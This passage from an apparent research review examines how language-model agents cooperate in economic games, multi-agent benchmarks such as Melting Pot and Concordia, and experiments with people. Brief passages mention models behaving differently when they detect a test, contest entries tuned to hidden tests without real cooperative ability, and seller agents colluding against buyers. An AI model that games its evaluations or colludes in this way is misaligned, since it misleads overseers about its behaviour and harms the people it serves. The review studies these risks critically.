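On the grid, people differed from each other more than twice as much as the agents did. On the irregular network, the agents' spread looks similar to people's, but the researchers also compared the agents with weighted coins. They replaced each person with a coin that came up "cooperate" as often as people did on average. With each group ranked from least to most cooperative, the coins' rates differed from people's by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the agents' rates by 9.1. The coins had the advantage of the correct average, but they had no strategy.

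The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, but on the grid, Llama agents that had just defected were less likely to. Among Llama agents that had just cooperated, the chance of cooperating again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced this error to about 26 points, so a lack of randomness did not fully explain it.

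Such a simulation may be good enough to forecast the average in a nearly identical experiment, but it is a poor guide to what people would do under a new rule, because that depends on how individuals respond.

### Copying, norms and learning

An agent that gives more after joining a generous group may be copying the others, may have adopted a norm of giving, or may have learned that giving benefits it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tried to distinguish these explanations in 108 sessions of the ten-player game described at the start of this section. In each group, up to two players were programs that always gave everything they had, and the others were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

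Without planted cooperators, the models typically started by giving about 55 per cent of their wealth, and in the baseline condition this fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One planted cooperator nearly stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. The researchers then removed the history of the game, kept only each agent's latest summary of its beliefs, and told the agent that it would play a single round with nine strangers. Agents from generous groups gave no more than agents from other groups, except for GPT-4.1 agents that had played with two planted cooperators and had seen what each player gave.

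Hu and colleagues conclude that most agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. The transfer test rules out a lasting habit of giving to anyone, but it changed too many things at once to rule out every norm. Many people follow the norm "give if others give", and they might also give little to strangers in a single round. The agents had also lost most of their memory of the generous group. A fairer test would let the agents keep that memory and start another repeated game with strangers. An agent that had adopted a norm should then give generously in the first round, before it has seen what the others give.

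Partners that follow a script offer a more direct test of copying. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five programs that always paid nothing, or with five that always paid the maximum of 4 units. The first two rows of the table are worked out from simple rules, and the others are the models' average totals over ten rounds:

| | Partners pay nothing | Partners pay 4 a round |
|---|---|---|
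| Starts with 2, then copies | 2 | 38 |
| Always pays an equal share | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

None of the models simply copied its partners' contributions, although Claude tended towards this. Qwen contributed more when its partners contributed nothing. Gemini contributed about 2 units a round, as a norm of equal shares would require, and stopped once the target was secured or out of reach. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed least when its partners were generous, which suggests that it was responding to its own payoff. Grok and Qwen kept contributing after their contributions could no longer affect the outcome. They may have lost track of the total, since the prompt listed every contribution but not the sum.

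Learning is harder to show, because an agent can respond to its partners in a fixed way without learning. Teo measured this fixed response by telling models how much the other players gave on average and asking how much they would give. The largest Qwen 2.5 model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, much as people do. In the repeated game, however, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, while people's fell. Teo concludes, partly from this result, that models do not revise their reasoning as they play.

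A flat line is weak evidence for that conclusion when all the players are copies of one model. If each player gives 5 tokens plus half of the others' average contribution, a group that starts at 10 tokens each stays at 10 (5 + 0.5 × 10), and its members have nothing new to learn. An experimenter could use scripted partners to give them something to learn. Two copies of a model could see the same latest round after different histories, one with partners who had always been generous and one with partners who had repeatedly stopped giving after a good round. An agent that only copied or responded in a fixed way to the last round would give the same amount in both cases, while an agent that had learned about its partners would give less to the unreliable ones.

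## Whether behaviour in games predicts teamwork on scientific tasks

Game scores can help a developer build a team of agents only if they have predictive validity, meaning that they predict how a model will work with others. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested this by having language models play six economic games, then putting copies of each model into teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports. The April version covered 35 models, and an October revision covered 41. Anyone can download these models, and the largest has 70 billion parameters.

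### Two games about relying on others

Four of the games are variants of ones in the previous section: a public goods game, a collective-risk game, and a common-pool game with and without punishment. The other two are new here.

In the weakest-link game, each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10:

payoff = 2 × lowest effort in the group − own effort

If everyone chooses 10, each player earns 10. If one player chooses 3 instead, that player earns 3 (2 × 3 − 3) and the other nine lose 4 each (2 × 3 − 10). Slacking lowers the slacker's own payoff too, so this is not a social dilemma. Any effort level that all the players share is a Nash equilibrium, and the only reason to choose a lower one is doubt about what the others will choose.

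The team production game takes its name from the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Two teams of five workers share a pool of 200 units. Each worker takes between 0 and 10 units to do their own job well, and pays 1 for each unit. A worker's quality is the number of units taken divided by 10, and the qualities multiply:

team production = 1,000 × (units left in the pool ÷ 200) × product of the five qualities

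If both teams produce at least 50, every worker receives 20. Otherwise nobody receives anything.

| Units each worker takes | Production per team | Payoff per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

The best amount is 6. If one worker takes 5 while the other nine take 6, that worker's team produces about 46 and all ten lose their reward.

### Profiles of six scores

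Kumar and colleagues ran each version of a game 50 times. A model's average choices in the six games form its cooperative profile. The researchers also scored how close the choices came to each game's Pareto optimum, such as an effort of 10 in the weakest-link game or taking nothing from the common pool. They call this score "proximity" in the April version, but it behaves like a distance. A prompt to think about the other players lowered it by 0.038, and they count that as an improvement.

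In the weakest-link game, 64 per cent of results were within 20 per cent of the optimum (an effort of at least 8), compared with under 1 per cent in the common-pool game. The table compares three small models (Qwen3 4B and 8B, and Gemma 3 1B) with three larger ones (OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4).

| | Best for the group | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the weakest-link game | 10 | 9.9–10.0 | 6.1–9.5 |
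| Tokens taken from the common pool | 0 | 9.5–10.0 | 4.1–5.3 |
| Tokens paid per round to prevent a disaster | about 1.25 | 8.7–9.8 | 1.0–2.1 |

The small models probably choose a number near 10 in any game, which makes them look like ideal partners in the first row and as greedy as the rules allow in the second. Detecting this pattern requires a profile across games rather than a single game.

### The scientific teams

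Each project passed through four teams, which prepared the data, built models of it, evaluated those models and wrote the report. Every team had two or three copies of the same language model in different roles. The projects covered interacting species, faulty sensor readings, patients' responses to treatment and the mapping of a resource. The researchers generated the datasets themselves, so they knew which findings a good report should include.

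All four teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which paid for every token. A team could ask an earlier team to redo its work, but that was expensive. When only 15 per cent of the budget was left, the agents had to stop and hand in what they had.

GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. Its grades correlated closely with those of a second judge, from Google, on quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less on accuracy (0.59). Two experts also graded 50 reports for the October revision, and GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy grades differed from theirs by an average of 0.76 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over many reports partly cancels out such errors, unless the judge favours the writing style of certain models.

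### How well the games predicted the reports

The statistical model adds up several influences:

report score = baseline + game scores + general ability + working conditions + noise

General ability covers two benchmarks (one for instruction following and one for knowledge and reasoning), the model's size, and whether it reasons before answering. Working conditions include the project, the budget and the team size. The analysis also accounts for the uncertainty in each game score.

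These are the April estimates, from 34 models and 1,462 combinations of model and conditions. Each is the change in a report's score, from 0 to 1, when a game score rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. The ranges are 95 per cent credible intervals.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +0.048 (0.036 to 0.060) | +0.091 (0.060 to 0.122) | +0.150 (0.079 to 0.218) |
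| Team production: units taken | −0.008 (−0.015 to −0.001) | −0.146 (−0.166 to −0.126) | −0.216 (−0.256 to −0.174) |
| Common pool: tokens taken | −0.022 (−0.044 to 0.001) | +0.827 (0.759 to 0.898) | +0.748 (0.609 to 0.890) |
| Common pool with punishment: tokens taken | −0.006 (−0.031 to 0.017) | −0.632 (−0.712 to −0.555) | −0.578 (−0.731 to −0.425) |
| Public goods | −0.041 (−0.065 to −0.017) | +0.321 (0.259 to 0.383) | +0.001 (−0.128 to 0.125) |
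| Collective risk | 0.000 (−0.001 to 0.001) | +0.012 (0.009 to 0.015) | −0.004 (−0.010 to 0.002) |

The weakest-link game is the only one in which more cooperative play was clearly associated with better reports on all three measures. Its effect on accuracy is small in absolute terms but larger relative to the average accuracy score, which was only about 0.26. Behaviour in the collective-risk game predicted almost nothing about the reports. Higher public goods scores were associated with better quality but worse accuracy.

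The result for team production is harder to interpret than Kumar and colleagues suggest. Workers in this game contribute by taking units, but the paper describes the models that took more units as withdrawing from joint work. The best amount is also in the middle of the scale, at 6 units. A straight-line estimate therefore treats a model that takes 3 units and one that takes 9 as opposites, even though both are equally far from the best amount.

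In the common-pool game without punishment, greedier models wrote better and more complete reports, with an estimated effect on quality of 0.827. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models that take more resources also produce more output. The estimate for the version with punishment was negative (−0.632), which they interpret as a sign that a model's restraint matters when others can punish it. But an effect of 0.827 would cover most of the scale, and two estimates this large with opposite signs often appear when two predictors nearly duplicate each other, so neither is safe to interpret separately. A model one standard deviation greedier in both versions has a predicted gain in quality of only about 0.2 (0.827 − 0.632).

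The intervals are also probably too narrow. A model has the same game scores in all its conditions, so the study has at most 34 independent cases, not 1,462. The formula has no term for other differences between models that affect the quality of their reports, so it treats about 43 results per model as separate evidence. In the worst case, where all of a model's results share the same error, the intervals should be about 6.6 times as wide (the square root of 43), and the interval for the weakest-link effect on accuracy would run from about −0.03 to 0.13. The correct interval is between these extremes, and repeating the analysis with a term for each model would estimate it.

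### Teamwork or general ability

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a cooperative disposition is distinct from general ability, because the game scores still predicted the reports with the controls in place. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* also provides evidence that the two are distinct. In that study, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible group result, although it lost nothing by helping and was instructed to help.

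The October revision adds a mathematics benchmark to the controls, but none of them measures how well a model does this kind of analysis by itself. According to the instructions for the weakest-link game, everyone does best when all players choose 10. A model that reads instructions carefully may choose 10 for that reason and also write better reports, without being any better at teamwork. A good control would have one copy of each model do the whole project alone. If weakest-link effort predicted the quality of those reports as well as it predicts the quality of team reports, it would be measuring something other than cooperation.

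A report's grade measures teamwork only indirectly. *Beyond Task Success*, a study of agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen, also measures how much work they duplicate, how quickly they respond, whether their messages are useful and whether the team still works with a different partner. Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of cooperation in the teams' discussions, but models that played more cooperatively did not use significantly more cooperative language.

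The prompt to think about the other players was the closest thing to an intervention in the study. It made play slightly more cooperative but had no detectable effect on the reports. This is weak evidence against the idea that cooperative play and good teamwork have a common cause that developers could strengthen, although such a small change in play might have affected the reports too little to detect.

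The study also doesn't show how a model would work with a less reliable partner, because each team was made of copies of one model, which share the same habits.

Kumar and colleagues recommend the games as a screening test that uses few tokens. About 20 runs of a game give a stable score, and they estimate that these runs produce under 1,000 tokens of output, compared with 67,000 to 481,000 tokens for a team project. However, the project figure includes text that the models read, which accounts for most of the tokens in a typical project. The October revision gives medians of about 164,000 tokens in total and 30,000 of output. A full profile also needs six games with several players each. Screening still uses fewer tokens, especially since a fair trial of a team takes many projects, but the difference is smaller than that comparison suggests.

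### Measuring properties instead

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (Cooperative AI Foundation, November 2025) that more experiments with toy games are unlikely to help. The games are too simple to generalise from, but in more complicated ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from reasoning ability. Models are also sensitive to wording, and the classic games appear in their training data. They may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

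Tilli's remaining objection is that current models are not very good at pursuing goals, so their cooperation may result from incompetence and give false reassurance. The small models that always choose a number near 10 are a good example. The objection is weaker for newer models, such as GPT-5, which adapted to its opponents in rock-paper-scissors.

Experiments support the objection about wording. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) described seven economic tasks in many ways without changing the payoffs. Suppose a model shares money equally with "Player B" but keeps 70 per cent when the other player is "Employee 47". A formula fitted to its choices under the first description would then fail under the second. In the study, formulas fitted under other descriptions often predicted choices worse than one fitted under the description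 being tested. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was more consistent than the others, which were mostly small or old. Kumar and colleagues found almost no difference between two wordings of their games, but they compared only two, and shifts in opposite directions by different models can cancel out in an average.

Tilli proposes to measure specific properties, such as whether an agent keeps its commitments even when this leaves it worse off, resents others' gains, judges correctly whom to trust, or is easy to exploit. Researchers would study how each property affects interactions between agents, and separately measure the extent to which a given agent has it. They could test a property in many different tasks, some of them hard to recognise as tests. They would also distinguish capabilities from propensities, since an agent that can deceive may not tend to do so. They would rely less on games,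 using them to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.

Tilli acknowledges that this approach depends on choosing and defining the right properties. The two sides also differ less than they seem to. Effort in weakest-link games partly reflects what a model assumes about strangers, which is one of the properties on Tilli's list. Tilli's 2026 workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact, and measuring those will require something like a game.

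Researchers can also infer traits from ordinary work. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 records of agents doing real tasks and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. They started with 318 features of how agents act and write, and kept the 79 that were stable within a task, fairly consistent across tasks and different enough between models. They grouped these features into six traits, including planfulness, which correlated with success on the tasks. The models' descriptions of their own personalities correlated only weakly with the traits, at 0.11 on average. Studying real tasks avoids the artificiality of games, but the researchers excluded records in which several agents worked together, so the traits are not yet evidence about cooperation.

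The fairest way to compare the two approaches would be to test their predictions. Researchers could fix the formula using the 41 models, then use it to predict how well newer and larger models work in mixed teams on real data. The results would favour Kumar and colleagues if game scores made the predictions more accurate than benchmarks and solo work alone, and Tilli if only separate tests of trustworthiness or exploitability did. The formula might soon become inaccurate, because Affonso found that cooperation can change sharply from one generation of a company's models to the next. To test whether the link is causal, researchers could train a model to put in more effort in the weakest-link game and see whether its teams then write better reports.

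## Building agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners

Researchers can also build findings about people into agents. For example, if a dislike of unfairness helps people cooperate, a developer can program an agent with a similar dislike and see how its behaviour changes. Agents built this way often do well with the partners they trained with, so pairing them with unfamiliar partners is a harder test.

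### Turning a dislike of inequality into a reward

Many people will give up money to avoid an unequal outcome, a tendency that economists call inequity aversion. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put it into a formula in 1999, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used that formula to train agents. For player i in a group of N, it is:

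utility = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here r is a player's payoff, and each sum covers all the other players j. The number α sets how much player i minds being behind the others, a crude version of envy, and β sets how much player i minds being ahead, a crude version of guilt.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal play a public goods game with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5. If all three give everything, each ends with 15. If only Ana keeps her tokens, she ends with 20 and the others with 10. Her utility is then 20 − β × (10 + 10)/2, or 20 − 10β. If β is above 0.5, this is less than 15, so she does better by contributing.

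Envy promotes cooperation by motivating agents to punish free-riders. When Ana free-rides, Ben's utility is 10 − α × (10 + 0)/2, or 10 − 5α. If he pays 1 token to take 3 from her, he has 9, Ana has 17 and Cal still has 10, so his utility is 9 − α × (8 + 1)/2, or 9 − 4.5α. Ben is therefore better off punishing Ana if α is above 2.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two video games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch that players have stripped bare. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to deduct 50 from another player.

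The formula assumes that everyone receives rewards at the same moment, but in these games one agent may eat now and another later. The researchers therefore compared running totals of each player's rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is a tenth of the 0.5 in the example, but a guilty agent is penalised at every step while it is ahead. If nine tenths of the total carries over to the next step, a single apple counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times, and the guilt penalty can add up to half an apple.

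Ordinary learning agents failed in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did much better, and two of the five regularly cleaned the river. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent in a group of five was enough to protect the apples, because it fined those that took too many. The fines wasted a large part of what the group gained.

As a control, the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the signal works as an early warning. An agent that strips a patch would otherwise have to connect that choice with a shortage much later. The researchers then gave the agents simple versions of the dictator game, in which a person decides how much money to give a stranger. Guilty agents gave apples away even when they could only lose by it, as many people do.

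The design has two weaknesses outside the laboratory. Each agent could see everyone else's running total, which a real partner might keep private. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup depended on most of the group being guilty.

### An agent that threatens, promises and keeps its word

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, wanted an agent that was harder to exploit and that learned within a few rounds. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across the 144 distinct types of two-player, two-option game. A generous version of tit-for-tat did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not consistently in the other games. Only S++ ranked near the top on all six of their measures, whether games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

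S++ chooses among a set of ready-made strategies, which it works out from the payoffs before play begins. Some propose a joint plan and punish a partner who departs from it. The plans range from even splits to ones that favour S++. It also keeps an aspiration level, the payoff per round that it currently considers achievable, and ignores any strategy that could not reach it. After following a strategy for m rounds with an average payoff of R, it updates the level:

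new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × R

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 8, mutual defection gives each 5, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 10. If S++ starts with an aspiration of 9, it will try to exploit its partner, because mutual cooperation falls short of that. Suppose the partner retaliates and both earn 5. If λ is 0.9 and S++ changes strategy every five rounds, its aspiration will have fallen to 0.59 × 9 + 0.41 × 5 = 7.4 by the time it next chooses, and cooperation becomes acceptable. Crandall and colleagues saw a similar sequence when S++ played a copy of itself in Chicken, a game in which the worst outcome comes when neither player gives way. S++ tried to bully its partner, failed, and switched to fair strategies.

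With people, however, S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. The researchers then added messages from a fixed list, such as proposals, threats and praise, and called the new version S#. Before each round, S# announces what its current strategy calls for. It also favours strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal.

In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played three games against each other and S#, without knowing which partner they had. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# did better than either pairing. S# usually kept its promises and kept cooperating once cooperation was established, while many people broke promises or tried to gain an extra point, which nearly always lowered their own scores in the end. The researchers estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly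 as well as pairs of S# if they had been as honest and loyal.

*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a follow-up study, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot talk to them. The original experiment hid the partner's identity, so it could not show whether people would cooperate with S# if they knew it was a machine.

### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

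Agents that learn together adapt to each other's habits. Suppose two players earn a point if they choose the same colour out of three. Any pair that trains together will settle on a colour and then match every time. If each pair chose its colour at random, players from different pairs will match only a third of the time, even though no player has become less skilled or less willing to cooperate.

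Division of labour causes a similar problem. A group may do well because two members always clean and three always harvest, but a new group of three harvesters and no cleaners will starve.

Agents trained only with cooperators may also have no defence against partners who don't cooperate. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward. In two coordination games, several of these "prosocial" agents did about as well in training as agents that maximised their own reward. With unfamiliar partners, their scores were closer to those of random play, because they had never trained with defectors.

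### Melting Pot

Leibo and colleagues' test suite, Melting Pot, measures how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners. Each test has two parts. The substrate is the physical game, such as Cleanup, with its map and rules. The background population is a set of agents that the researchers have trained to behave in particular ways. One, for instance, cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. Developers may train their own agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents don't meet the background population until the test and cannot learn during it.

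The tests vary the mix of players:

- **Resident:** the tested agents are in the majority, and a few strangers join them. This can show whether their cooperation survives newcomers.
- **Visitor:** the tested agents are in the minority. They may have to notice and follow the strangers' conventions.
- **Universalisation:** every player is a copy of one tested agent. A harvester that relies on others to clean fails here.

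The score is the average reward of the tested agents, rescaled so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the tested agents average 50 apples, the worst agent averages 10 and the best averages 90, the score is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5. The best agent is often one trained directly on that test, so its reward shows roughly what is achievable.

The strangers' rewards don't count toward the score, so a visitor that takes 60 apples and leaves the strangers with 10 each will outscore one that takes 50 and leaves them with 50 each. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explain this choice in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and 250 tests. In purely competitive games, everyone's rewards always add up to zero, so the total would be useless as a score. But the score they chose measures how well an agent does among strangers, which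 is only part of being a good partner.

In the 2021 results, the choice of measure affected which agents looked better. Prosocial agents generally scored lower than selfish ones, but only they learned to play Cleanup clearly better than chance. Background players also earned more on average when they met prosocial agents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* also compares the rewards of the contest's leading entries with those of the background players, and supports using other measures alongside the main score.

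### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held in 2024, applied the same design to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on agents from 25 teams. The agents described their actions in words, and a program called the game master determined what happened. They faced five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants playing social dilemmas on a reality show.

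Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so nobody could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the software around the model, such as the code that stored memories or guided its reasoning. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on hidden ones with different places, times, group sizes and partners.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, a standard "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the social skills they thought it needed. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed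 from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

Smith and colleagues conclude that few agents generalised well. The average score of 0.426 does not establish this alone, since even a perfect agent may not reach the theoretical maximum with stubborn partners. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that they had tuned their agents to the practice set. However, the hidden scenarios may also have been harder. Running the unchanged baseline agent on both sets would show how much of the drop came from difficulty.

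Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Separating public and hidden scenarios is still useful because it can reveal tuning in an agent of any size.

### When people know that their partner is a machine

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, a gap that researchers call the machine penalty. Hiding the machine's identity can reduce the gap, but it means deceiving people. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, looked for another way, in an experiment with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner every round and an exchange of free-form messages before each choice. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents, now an old model,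 with one of three personalities:

- **Cooperative:** tries to achieve the best joint result.
- **Selfish:** tries to maximise its own points.
- **Fair:** dislikes unequal results but puts its own interest slightly first.

The fair personality is again based on inequity aversion, but described in a prompt instead of a formula. When students knew whether their partners were human, they cooperated about as often with fair agents as with other people. They cooperated less with cooperative agents and much less with selfish ones. The main results were the same when the researchers withheld this information.

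Cooperative agents may have done worse because they were safe to exploit. They almost always cooperated, and a student who met a new one every round could defect each time without consequences. Under the payoffs given earlier, defecting would earn the student 10 points a round instead of 8.

Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises, as the fair agents did, and they suggest that such agents seem more like people. But they acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and the fair agents also differed from the others in what they wrote and how they chose. The researchers could test the link by pairing students with a version of the fair agent that always kept its promises. If students cooperated just as often with that version, developers would have no reason to build agents that break their word.

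People's behaviour may also depend on who gets the machine's winnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that more than 160 studies had treated the machine's payoff in very different ways. In their experiment with 1,198 participants, people were considerably more generous and reciprocated more when they knew a person would receive that payoff. A shopping agent that bargains for a customer may therefore get a different response from one that seems to represent nobody. Experiments on the machine penalty are hard to compare unless they report who participants thought would receive the machine's payoff.

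AI can affect cooperation even when all the players are people. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants who could not use AI themselves played a public goods game and a weakest-link game. Those who knew that the other members of their group were allowed to consult AI contributed less and chose lower effort. They also felt more distant from the others and expected less of them.

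The proportion of conditional cooperators stayed about the same, so lower expectations could explain much of the drop. If this is the cause, making AI advice more cooperative will not help until people believe it is more cooperative. Tests that pair an agent with one partner would miss the problem, because the people who change their behaviour may never interact with the agent.

### Training language models to cooperate

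The fair agents followed a prompt, but developers can also train a language model to cooperate. This can work, but it can also be fragile. As described earlier, Mistral-7B carried cooperation over from a different game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Avalon-M1 sustained its high contributions only when players could punish each other.

The Mistral result is evidence of transfer, but of a narrow kind, because the model was playing copies of itself. Prosocial agents in Melting Pot looked equally good until they met defectors. A stricter test of transfer would include partners that exploit generosity, and games in which the players should not cooperate, such as when two sellers' agents could agree to keep prices high at the buyers' expense.

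The psychologists Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna plan to study collusion of this kind, among other risks, according to the Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026). Their project will test which norms and institutions from human societies help groups of AI agents cooperate. It will also judge the resulting norms by explicit standards of fairness, because the punishments that sustain cooperation can sustain harmful customs just as well.

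Rewards based on moral judgement also require that judgement to be consistent. The Centre cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues in which four leading models changed a moral judgement in up to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations were presented in a different order. If a developer used such a model to assign rewards, an agent could earn more by presenting its reasons in a favourable order.

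### From test to training and back

A developer can combine behavioural tests and training in a loop. Suppose that an agent never forgives a partner who defects once:

1. **Test:** use controls, such as a partner that can retaliate, to tell a grudge from exploitation.
2. **Train:** reward the missing behaviour, such as returning to cooperation when the partner does.
3. **Retest:** use new games and partners, including some that defect repeatedly to take advantage of forgiveness.
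4. **Repeat:** use any new failure to design the next test.

The reward should depend on how the agent behaves as well as on its results. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. A reward for the discount alone would reinforce both methods. They also cite robot controllers that switch motors only fully on or fully off. These controllers match ordinary ones on standard benchmarks but could damage a real machine.

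Hughes and colleagues completed most of one pass through this loop. They took a preference from experiments with people, turned it into a reward, and checked it with versions of the dictator game. The next pass would start from their finding that guilty agents can be exploited.

In *After 150 years of watching*, Abdai and Miklósi (2022) propose a related approach called synthetic ethology. Researchers would build robots that embody a theory of how an animal solves a problem and put them among real animals, rather than relying on observation alone. Their main example is the scrub jay, which often moves food it has hidden if another bird was watching. Some researchers think the jay understands what the other bird saw, while others think it has learned a simple rule. A robot jay could follow the rule "hide the food again if somebody was watching" in a flock of real jays. If the robot lost more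 food than the real jays, or needed far more experience to do as well, the rule would not fully explain their behaviour.

In one early attempt, Landgraf and colleagues built a robot bee that imitated the dance bees use to direct each other to food. It made real bees more eager to forage, but only a few followed it. Another early attempt, a simulation of a dog's attachment to its owner, needed many more rules than its designers had expected. Difficulties like these are useful because they show where a theory is incomplete.

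Abdai and Miklósi want to understand animal minds rather than build better partners for people, but their method is relevant to cooperation because the animals help to judge the robot. If bees ignore a robot bee, they have detected a difference, even if the experimenters can't see one. Success is harder to interpret, because a robot that copes with life in a flock of jays shows only one way to do so, and real jays may do it differently.

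### When the test becomes the target

Once developers train an agent to pass a test, its score is a less reliable guide to how it will behave elsewhere. This can happen even when the test items are secret. In 2023, the *Melting Pot Contest* organisers challenged teams to build agents that could cooperate with new partners in unforeseen situations. They kept the 51 final tests hidden, but the teams knew the games, and the winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular ones.

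In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results to see what the scores had measured. They used the method that Burden and colleagues had developed for Animal-AI, with seven social demands, such as reciprocity and following conventions. Each test involves only some of these demands. An entry's expected score on a test is the product of seven numbers, one per demand. Each number is the entry's ability to meet the demand if the test involves it, and otherwise a base rate that reflects how well the entry does without that demand.

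Take two invented entries. Entry A has a base rate of 0.97 and an ability of 0.6 on every demand, while entry B has 0.93 and 0.8:

| | Tests with no social demand | Tests with one social demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 81% | 50% | 65% |
| Entry B | 60% | 52% | 56% |

If the tests are split evenly between the two kinds, A wins easily, although B is better whenever a social ability matters. Tešić and colleagues found signs of this in the real contest. High-scoring entries had higher base rates, and some low-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The researchers suggest some leading teams may have concentrated on tests where cooperation brought little advantage.

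A high base rate could also reflect general skill at the games, as the researchers acknowledge. The labels were imperfect too. Some demands always appeared together, and the analysis kept only demands associated with lower scores. The winner's hand-written rules are clearer evidence that an entry could win without a general ability to cooperate.

The loop described above carries the same risk, because every retest that guides a decision becomes part of the training. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good versions of an agent, and random variation in test scores has a standard deviation of 0.05. The top-scoring version will score about 0.09 too high on average. A developer who keeps it will see an improvement that does not exist, and another after the next round.

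Testing the chosen version again, with partners and games that played no part in the choice, removes this error. The new games need to be of a different kind to reveal an agent that, like the contest winner, has learned to do well in only one kind of game. The final test should also use a measure that the training did not reward. For an agent trained to maximise its own reward or its group's, that measure could be how well the strangers did.

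## Experiments on how agents choose

Researchers use choice experiments to investigate why an agent picks one product over another. A purchase alone does not show the reason, just as the Melting Pot contest's scores did not show how the winner had earned them. In these experiments, researchers change one feature of a situation, hold the rest fixed and measure how much the choices shift.

### Two kettles

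Suppose an agent is choosing between two kettles. Kettle A costs £30 and has 4.5 stars, and kettle B costs £25 and has 4 stars. The experimenter runs each version 100 times and shows A first in half of the runs, so that a habit of picking the first product cancels out. These are invented results:

| Version | Agent chooses A | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | – |
| A costs £25 | 65% | +15 points |
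| A has 4 stars | 10% | −40 points |
| A is already in the basket | 80% | +30 points |

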